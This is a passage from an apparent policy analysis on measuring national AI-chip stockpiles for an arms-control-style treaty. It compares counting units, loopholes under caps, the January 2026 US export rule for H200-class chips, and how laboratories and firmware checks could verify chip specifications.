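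Exemptions for small or ordinary items are less promising. The Ryujo and clusters of PCs fell outside limits because each ship or machine was below a threshold, and Nvidia's A800 and H800 later fell outside export controls in a similar way. Negotiators could fix the naval rule while Japan was still building its first such ship, but a chip designer might deliver hundreds of thousands of exempt processors before the parties met again.

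Chips differ from ships and missiles most in how fast they improve. Under the Washington treaty, a state could generally replace a battleship only 20 years after its completion. Nvidia went from the H100 to Rubin in about four years and raised the TPP of each chip almost ninefold. Of these precedents, only computer export controls faced similar growth, and officials raised the limits repeatedly before replacing the unit.

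Changes in how AI chips are used are also harder to see. Japan had to take the Mogami cruisers into a dockyard to give them larger guns. Turning reactor fuel into weapons material requires building or converting an enrichment plant. An operator can switch AI chips from inference to training by loading different software, and the building looks the same from outside. START could give bombers a lower weight because a bomber can't become a missile. A lower weight for chips that a state says it uses only for inference would need a restriction that the operator could not easily reverse, such as the bandwidth limits that the MIRI draft allows.

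A chip agreement could freeze its weights for a set period, as Kyoto did, but the period would have to be much shorter. Methane's official weight rose by only 19% between the two Kyoto periods, whereas new chip models could make up most of a country's total within three years.

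## One number or several: two example stockpiles counted every way

A conversion table has a row for each chip model and a column for each quantity measured, so choosing a unit means choosing which column to add up. The table below gives dense rates for seven chips.

| Chip | FP16, TFLOP/s | 8-bit, TFLOP/s | TPP | Memory bandwidth, TB/s | Memory, GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A800, 80 GB | 312 | 624 | 4,992 | 2.04 | 80 |
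| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 96 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,824 | 3.35 | 80 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | 15,824 | 4.8 | 141 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 8.0 | 288 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 752 | 1,504 | 12,032 | 3.2 | 128 |
| Google TPU v6e | 918 | 1,836 | 14,688 | 1.64 | 32 |

Most of these figures follow from the makers' specifications, but the 910C's memory figures are inferred from comparisons with Nvidia hardware. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) puts the H200's memory bandwidth 50% above the 910C's, which implies 3.2 TB/s for the 910C. TechRadar reports that a system of 384 910Cs has 3.6 times the memory of Nvidia's GB200 rack, which works out to roughly 128 GB per 910C.

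Ready-made tables can mix rates with and without sparsity. Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* lists FP16 rates of 4,500 TFLOP/s with sparsity for Nvidia's B200 and 989 without it for the H200. This makes the B200 look 4.6 times as fast as the H200, when the ratio is about 2.3 if both are counted the same way.

### Two fleets

Suppose State A owns 150,000 B300s and 50,000 H200s. State B owns 50,000 A800s, 300,000 H20s and 150,000 Ascend 910Cs, a mix loosely based on the Chinese purchases that ChinaTalk counted.

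| Unit | State A | State B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 200,000 | 500,000 | 0.40 |
| Memory bandwidth, million TB/s | 1.44 | 1.78 | 0.81 |
| Memory capacity, million GB | 50.3 | 52.0 | 0.97 |
| FP16, million TFLOP/s | 424 | 173 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit (FP8 or INT8), million TFLOP/s | 849 | 346 | 2.5 |
| TPP, billion | 9.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| FP8, other chips at FP16 speed, million TFLOP/s | 849 | 217 | 3.9 |
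| FP4, other chips at 8-bit speed, million TFLOP/s | 2,349 | 346 | 6.8 |
| FP8, other chips at zero, million TFLOP/s | 849 | 89 | 9.6 |

Depending on the unit, State A's total ranges from two fifths of State B's to almost ten times as much. The ratio is highest when the unit is "FP8 operations" and the annex has no rule for chips without an FP8 mode. That would be an easy drafting mistake, and it would leave every A800 and 910C out of State B's declaration.

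State B leads in the first three rows because of its H20s, which supply only 26% of its FP16 speed but 67% of its memory bandwidth. Without them, the two states would have the same number of chips, and State A would lead on every other measure, with 2.2 times State B's memory capacity, 2.5 times its memory bandwidth and 4.8 times its TPP.

Several of these ratios reflect real differences in what the two stockpiles can do. At 50% utilization in FP16, State A could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five and a half days, while State B would need more than thirteen. But if both states ran copies of a 70-billion-parameter model in FP16, each serving one user at a time, State B could generate up to 12.7 million tokens a second and State A up to 10.3 million.

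Forecasts of real stocks also depend on how the chips are counted. IFP estimated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, the United States would obtain 21 times as much of the AI compute made in 2026 as China would. That figure rates Nvidia's Blackwell chips in FP8, and rating them in FP4 raises it to 49 times. An earlier IFP estimate, which used TPP, was 31 times.

### Buying to the cap

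A cap turns these differences into an incentive. A state that has reached its limit, or expects to, will look for the chip that does the most useful work per declared unit. The gain from doing so, compared with simply buying H100s, is:

gain = (useful output ÷ declared units, for the best chip) ÷ (the same ratio for an H100)

For training, FP16 speed can stand for useful output. For decode, memory bandwidth is a fair approximation when few users share a chip. Choosing from the seven chips above gives these gains:

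| Cap in | Best chip for training | Gain | Best chip for decode | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | B300 | 2.5 | B300 | 2.4 |
| FP16 speed | all equal | 1.0 | H20 | 8.0 |
| 8-bit speed | all about equal | 1.0 | H20 | 8.0 |
| FP8, other chips at FP16 speed | A800, 910C or TPU v6e | 2.0 | H20 | 8.0 |
| TPP | all equal except the B300, which is worse | 1.0 | H20 | 8.0 |
| Memory bandwidth | TPU v6e | 1.9 | all equal | 1.0 |
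| Memory capacity | TPU v6e | 2.3 | TPU v6e | 1.2 |

The arithmetic units have the largest loophole, but only for decode. When the unit is FP16 speed or TPP, no chip on the list offers a gain for training. A cap on the number of chips has a moderate loophole for both training and decode, and it widens with each chip generation. Nvidia's Rubin would already raise the training gain to 4.0.

The eightfold figure is an upper limit. In the published tests with large batches, H20s delivered about 1.7 to 2.6 times as much decode per unit of TPP as Nvidia's faster Hopper chips. The advantage approaches eightfold only when each user needs very fast answers and few users share a server.

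Exploiting the loophole also takes money and electricity. Under a TPP cap equal to a million H100s, a state could hold 6.7 million H20s. At the $11,500 price IFP uses, they would cost about $77 billion, compared with $31 billion for a million H100s at the 2025 price in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists a 400-watt power limit, so the H20s could draw up to 2.7 gigawatts, compared with 0.7 for the H100s. A rich state might accept both, because it would still get about three times as much memory bandwidth per dollar as it would from H100s.

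A state that designs its own chips could build ones well outside the range of this list. Groq's first chip, which keeps the model in on-chip SRAM, has about 63 times an H100's bandwidth per unit of TPP.

### A limit on each attribute

The obvious fix is to cap several totals at once. A state that stockpiles H20s would then reach the bandwidth limit long before the TPP limit.

Suppose the agreement allows 500,000 H100-equivalents of TPP, the same of memory bandwidth and the same of memory capacity:

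| H100-equivalents by | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 619,000 | 175,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 430,000 | 532,000 |
| Memory capacity | 628,000 | 650,000 |

Both states are over two of the three limits. State A could comply by giving up about 36,000 B300s. State B would have to give up 125,000 H20s, although it has used barely a third of its TPP allowance. It would surely object to losing chips under a memory limit when it has far less processing power than State A.

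Separate caps also leave a less obvious loophole, because a state can waste less of each cap by buying one kind of chip for training and another for decode (generating text). An ordinary chip rarely uses all its attributes at once. An H100 generating text leaves most of its arithmetic capacity idle, but the idle capacity still counts against the TPP cap.

If a state's caps equal a million H100s in both TPP and memory bandwidth, it could fill both exactly with 1,009,000 TPU v6e chips and 424,000 H20s. Using the TPUs for training and the H20s for decode, it would have the training speed of 937,000 H100s and the decode bandwidth of 506,000. A state with a million H100s would need 506,000 of them to match that decode bandwidth, leaving 494,000 for training. The specialised fleet would therefore train 1.9 times as fast with the same declared TPP and bandwidth.

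### Scoring a chip by its strongest attribute

A different repair gives each chip a single score, equal to the largest of its ratios to the H100:

| Chip | TPP | Bandwidth | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| A800 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| H200 | 1.00 | 1.43 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
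| B300 | 3.79 | 2.39 | 3.60 | 3.79 |

This closes every loophole in the attributes it covers, because a chip's score is at least as large as each of its ratios to the H100. No chip can therefore offer more TPP, bandwidth or memory per declared unit than an H100 does. The specialised fleet of TPUs and H20s would score 1.45 million and exceed a cap of one million.

The parties have to score each chip first and then add up the scores. If they instead added up each attribute across the fleet and took the largest total, the result would be the same as a separate cap on each attribute, and the specialised fleet would pass again. The cluster threshold in the MIRI draft uses this second method, since it applies if either TPP or memory is too high.

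The score also reduces the benefit of removing a number format. Without FP4, a B300 would fall from 3.79 to 2.53 by TPP, but its score would fall only to 3.60, because its memory would then determine the score.

The drawback is heavy overcounting. An A800 counts as a whole H100 because it has the same amount of memory, although it has less than a third of the arithmetic speed and 61% of the bandwidth. A million H20s count as 1.2 million H100s, which is two to five times what they delivered in the published tests. State A's total is 657,000 and State B's is 650,000, so the two stockpiles appear almost equal even though their FP16 speeds differ by a factor of 2.5.

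State B would object most under a cap. Its total under this rule is almost four times its TPP total. A limit of one million units would allow it 625,000 910Cs, which together have the FP16 speed of 475,000 H100s, while a state that could buy H100s would be allowed the full million. The rule penalises any chip whose proportions differ from those of the H100, an American product of 2022. If the declarations served only as a ranking, State A would object instead, because of the apparent tie.

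### Averages and market prices

An average overcounts less. The geometric mean of a chip's TPP and bandwidth ratios is their product's square root:

H20: √(0.15 × 1.19) = 0.42

Ascend 910C: √(0.76 × 0.96) = 0.85

Both results are close to what those chips achieved in tests. The H20 delivered 0.26 to 0.51 of an H100's performance, depending on the stage and the comparison, and the 910C delivered 0.84 to 0.90 in Huawei's own best-matched comparisons. But two chips are little evidence, and AMD's MI300X doesn't follow the pattern. The same formula would count it as 1.4 H100s, although it produced 17% fewer tokens than the H100 in the test at 700 watts.

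By this average, State A has 1.8 times as much as State B. The loopholes are smaller but remain. The largest gain from exploiting them is 1.4 for training, with the TPU v6e, and 2.8 for decode, with the H20. Equal weights for arithmetic and bandwidth are also arbitrary. Each state would propose weights that favored its own chips, and no measurement could prove either choice wrong.

Market prices can serve as weights that negotiators don't have to choose, and they reflect what buyers pay for arithmetic, memory, links and software together. IFP lists a median rental price of $41.24 an hour for a server with eight B300s and $22.58 for one with eight H200s. By price, a B300 would therefore count as 1.8 H200s, which is slightly more than its advantage in bandwidth (1.7) but less than in FP8 (2.5) or TPP (3.8).

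However, prices also reflect shortages, subsidies and export controls. The same chip can cost much more in China than in the United States, and a government that sets the price of domestic chips could lower its own declared total. An equal fall in all rental prices would not matter, but a new generation of chips usually lowers the price of older ones faster than their usefulness declines.

### Benchmarks as weights

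A benchmark replaces the formula with a test. Engineers run the same model on each chip, and the conversion table lists the results. The best-known benchmark suite for AI hardware is MLPerf, from the industry consortium MLCommons.

Measured results do correct some errors in the ratings. In the September 2026 round of MLPerf, a system with 72 of Nvidia's Rubin chips was 95% faster than the B300 generation, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026). The datasheets imply a lead of 60% in FP16, 133% in TPP or 250% in FP8, so none of these figures would have predicted the measured result well.

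A chip does not have one inference speed. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two MLPerf results for the same class of Rubin system. With 1,536 simultaneous requests, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, but nine out of ten users waited up to 9.2 seconds for their first token. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second, and nine out of ten users waited at most 0.2 seconds. The first rate is 61 times the second, and both come from legitimate ways of using the machine.

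This matters for a conversion table because chips do not all slow down or speed up in proportion. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍*, an article from December 2026, compares Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B200 using points read off graphs that DeepSeek published. Both tests used 64 chips and the same settings.

| Requests per chip | 950DT, tokens/s per chip | B200, tokens/s per chip | 950DT ÷ B200 |
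|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 0.93 |
| 32 | 6,800 | 10,500 | 0.65 |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 0.47 |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 0.36 |

At light loads, neither chip is limited by its arithmetic speed, and careful software can make up for much of the difference in hardware. At heavy loads, the B200's lead grows. For prefill, the ratio of the 950DT's performance to the B200's stayed near 0.37 at every batch size, although the 950DT's rated FP8 speed is only 0.18 of the B200's.

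A hundred thousand 950DTs could therefore be declared as 18,000, 36,000 or 93,000 B200s, depending on the number of requests per chip in the test. Under a cap, China would argue for 256 because it gives the lowest total, but it would have reason to prefer eight if the totals were used as a ranking. The article estimates from DeepSeek's published response speed that its real service runs at around 64 requests per chip, but DeepSeek has not disclosed the number.

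Like a discount for Ascend chips, the weights would also become outdated as software improved. HardverFokusz.hu reports that Nvidia's optimisations had raised some of its scores up to 1.6-fold since the previous version of the test. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports that the company's own optimising system tripled the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used program, on the same B200s. These older chips then beat every comparable published result for the B300 generation.

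Entrants can also prepare for the test. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark, and its *About InferenceX* warns that participants in other tests often submit software made specially for the benchmark. DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026) reports that one Chinese maker published selected workloads in which its new chip beat the H200. Under a cap, that maker's government could instead select workloads in which the chip did worse.

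It may not even be possible to score a chip on its own. Coding agents return to the same long conversation many times, so speed depends on how well the operator stores earlier results, moves them between servers and sends each request to the right server. SemiAnalysis calls this kind of inference "inherently a systems problem". Two states with the same chips but different storage or networks would get different scores, so the conversion table would need an entry for each system.

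Epoch AI's *Inference Performance Index* (Li 2026) falls between a formula and a test. It scores chips on memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to Nexithon Technologies, its reference is the GB300, the rack version of the B300. Such an index can count what H100-equivalents miss, but it still needs weights and a typical workload, and revising either would change every national total.

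### The US rule of January 2026

While researchers were debating composite scores, the US government wrote a rule that uses several attributes without combining them. The Bureau of Industry and Security published it in January 2026 to govern exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Until then, officials had refused such applications by default. The new rule lets them consider an application case by case if the chip stays below two limits:

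- a TPP of 21,000
- a total DRAM bandwidth of 6,500 GB per second

DRAM is ordinary working memory, and high-bandwidth memory is stacked DRAM. The H200 has a TPP of 15,824 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB per second, so it passes both tests. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also names, has a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB per second, so officials probably set the limits just above it.

A chip has to pass both tests, so a maker cannot offset too much of one attribute with less of the other. Nvidia's proposed B30A, with about half the performance of a B300, has less bandwidth than the H200 but fails because its TPP is near 30,000.

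Exporters must disclose more than the two limited figures. For each product, the application has to state:

- TPP
- total DRAM bandwidth
- interconnect bandwidth
- the capacity of the DRAM inside the chip's package
- peak power consumption at maximum TPP

They must also report how many units they have shipped to American customers and explain any change in the product's specifications since launch. The last requirement would be useful in a treaty because it would reveal when a new version is sold under an old name.

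The definitions are written to avoid double counting. DRAM bandwidth includes memory outside the package, such as the GDDR used in graphics cards. If a chip reaches some DRAM through its interconnect, the exporter can count that traffic as interconnect bandwidth instead, but has to include it in one of the two figures. Interconnect bandwidth covers both directions and all of the chip's inputs and outputs, except links to other chips in the same package. If the definition didn't specify both directions, two honest exporters could report figures that differ by a factor of two. NVIDIA lists 900 GB per second for the H200's NVLink, while SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists 450.

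None of the five figures includes on-chip SRAM. Groq's first chip has a TPP of about 6,000 and no DRAM, so its declared bandwidth would be zero and it would pass both tests. The gap is tolerable in an American export rule while few such chips are for sale, but a treaty would have to close it.

The rule also caps the aggregate TPP of a product sent to China and Macau at 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to customers in the United States since its launch. Every unit of a product should have the same TPP, so the cap amounts to at most one chip for China and Macau for every two for the United States. It therefore requires no conversion between different products, such as the H200 and the MI325X.

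IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* puts the initial ceiling at about 900,000 H200-equivalents. In TPP, that is 18 times what the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have allocated to most countries for three years. IAPS expected the ceiling to rise by about 150,000 a quarter, then level off as American customers moved to newer chips. The ceiling does not depend on how many chips China already has, so the rule measures a flow of exports and could not serve as a cap on a national stock.

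The rule's wording still leaves some doubt about whether the 50% test applies to each licence separately or to all licences together. The law firm Covington (2026) summarises the test as applying to chips exported "under the license", which could let two licences reach 100% between them. The rule's preamble refers to aggregate shipments of the product, which suggests a running total for all licences.

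Exporters must also certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American customers, and that the chips are not for military or weapons uses. They must describe the buyer's physical security and customer checks, and list remote users in China and seven other places. IAPS argues that the bureau has no reliable way to check the claims about supply, and little leverage over buyers once the chips are in China. The hardware specifications are easier to verify because a laboratory can test the chips before export.

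### Firmware and the laboratory

The January rule requires an independent laboratory to review every shipment before export. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial stake in the sale. It has to confirm that four of the five disclosed figures, all except peak power, are at or below what the exporter declared.

The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. The sample does not have to be large to catch ordinary cheating. If 1% of the chips in a big batch were faster than declared, a random sample of 299 would include at least one of them with a probability of 95%:

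1 − 0.99^299 = 0.95

If 10% were faster, 29 chips would be enough.

Sampling helps much less when every chip has the same hidden capability. A test can prove that a chip reaches a certain speed, but not that it would never go faster with different firmware, the low-level software that controls settings such as clock speeds and which links are active. Under the January rule, the laboratory is meant to confirm an upper limit, but a speed test can establish only a lower one.

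Even without special firmware, a modest understatement of peak speed could go undetected. Huawei's engineers reached 77–83% of the 910C's rated speed in large matrix multiplications. Suppose a chip with a true peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s also reaches 80%, and its maker declares a peak of 800. The laboratory would measure 800, as declared. To detect the understatement, it would have to calculate the peak from the number of arithmetic units and the clock speed, which requires design documents.

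Memory is easier to check, because technicians can X-ray the package to count the stacks and ask the memory's maker to confirm their capacity. The data rate remains easier to understate.

Links between chips may be the most uncertain figure. In 2023 Nvidia marketed a switch that could join up to 256 Hopper chips with NVLink, but it later listed the same generation of switch for only eight. IFP speculates that Nvidia disabled the larger networks in firmware and that Chinese engineers might be able to restore them. It cites a precedent from 2020, when Google joined two servers of eight A100s into one group of sixteen. Laboratory tests of single H200s, or even of a complete eight-chip server, would not show whether larger networks are possible.

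The October 2022 export rule was meant to cover such cases by counting the transfer rate that a chip could be programmed to reach. The January 2026 definitions of DRAM and interconnect bandwidth contain no similar wording.

The H20's remaining cores would reach about 584 TFLOP/s in FP16, instead of 148, if they ran at the H100's speed per core. If Nvidia had imposed that slowdown only in firmware and someone found a way to reverse it, State B's 300,000 H20s would together gain 131 million TFLOP/s. This would raise State B's FP16 total by three quarters and shrink State A's lead from 2.5-fold to 1.4-fold without any new chips.

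How the maker slows a chip therefore matters as much as the speed the laboratory measures. Under a rule like START's for downloading, a slowed chip would get the lower score only if its maker had disabled the circuits permanently, for instance by blowing tiny fuses on the die. Otherwise it would count at the speed its silicon could reach.

A treaty would also need tests after installation. Export officials see a chip once, as it leaves the country, but a declaring state keeps its chips and controls their firmware for years. Inspectors could take random chips from working servers and compare their firmware with a copy the maker deposited earlier.

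Finding an acceptable laboratory would be harder than under the US rule, which excludes laboratories controlled by Chinese companies. China would be very unlikely to send Ascend chips to an American laboratory, and American companies would be just as reluctant to share their designs with one in China. Each side could choose samples from the other's stock and have a jointly staffed laboratory test them, but the staff would still need enough design information to tell an inherently slow chip from one slowed by firmware.
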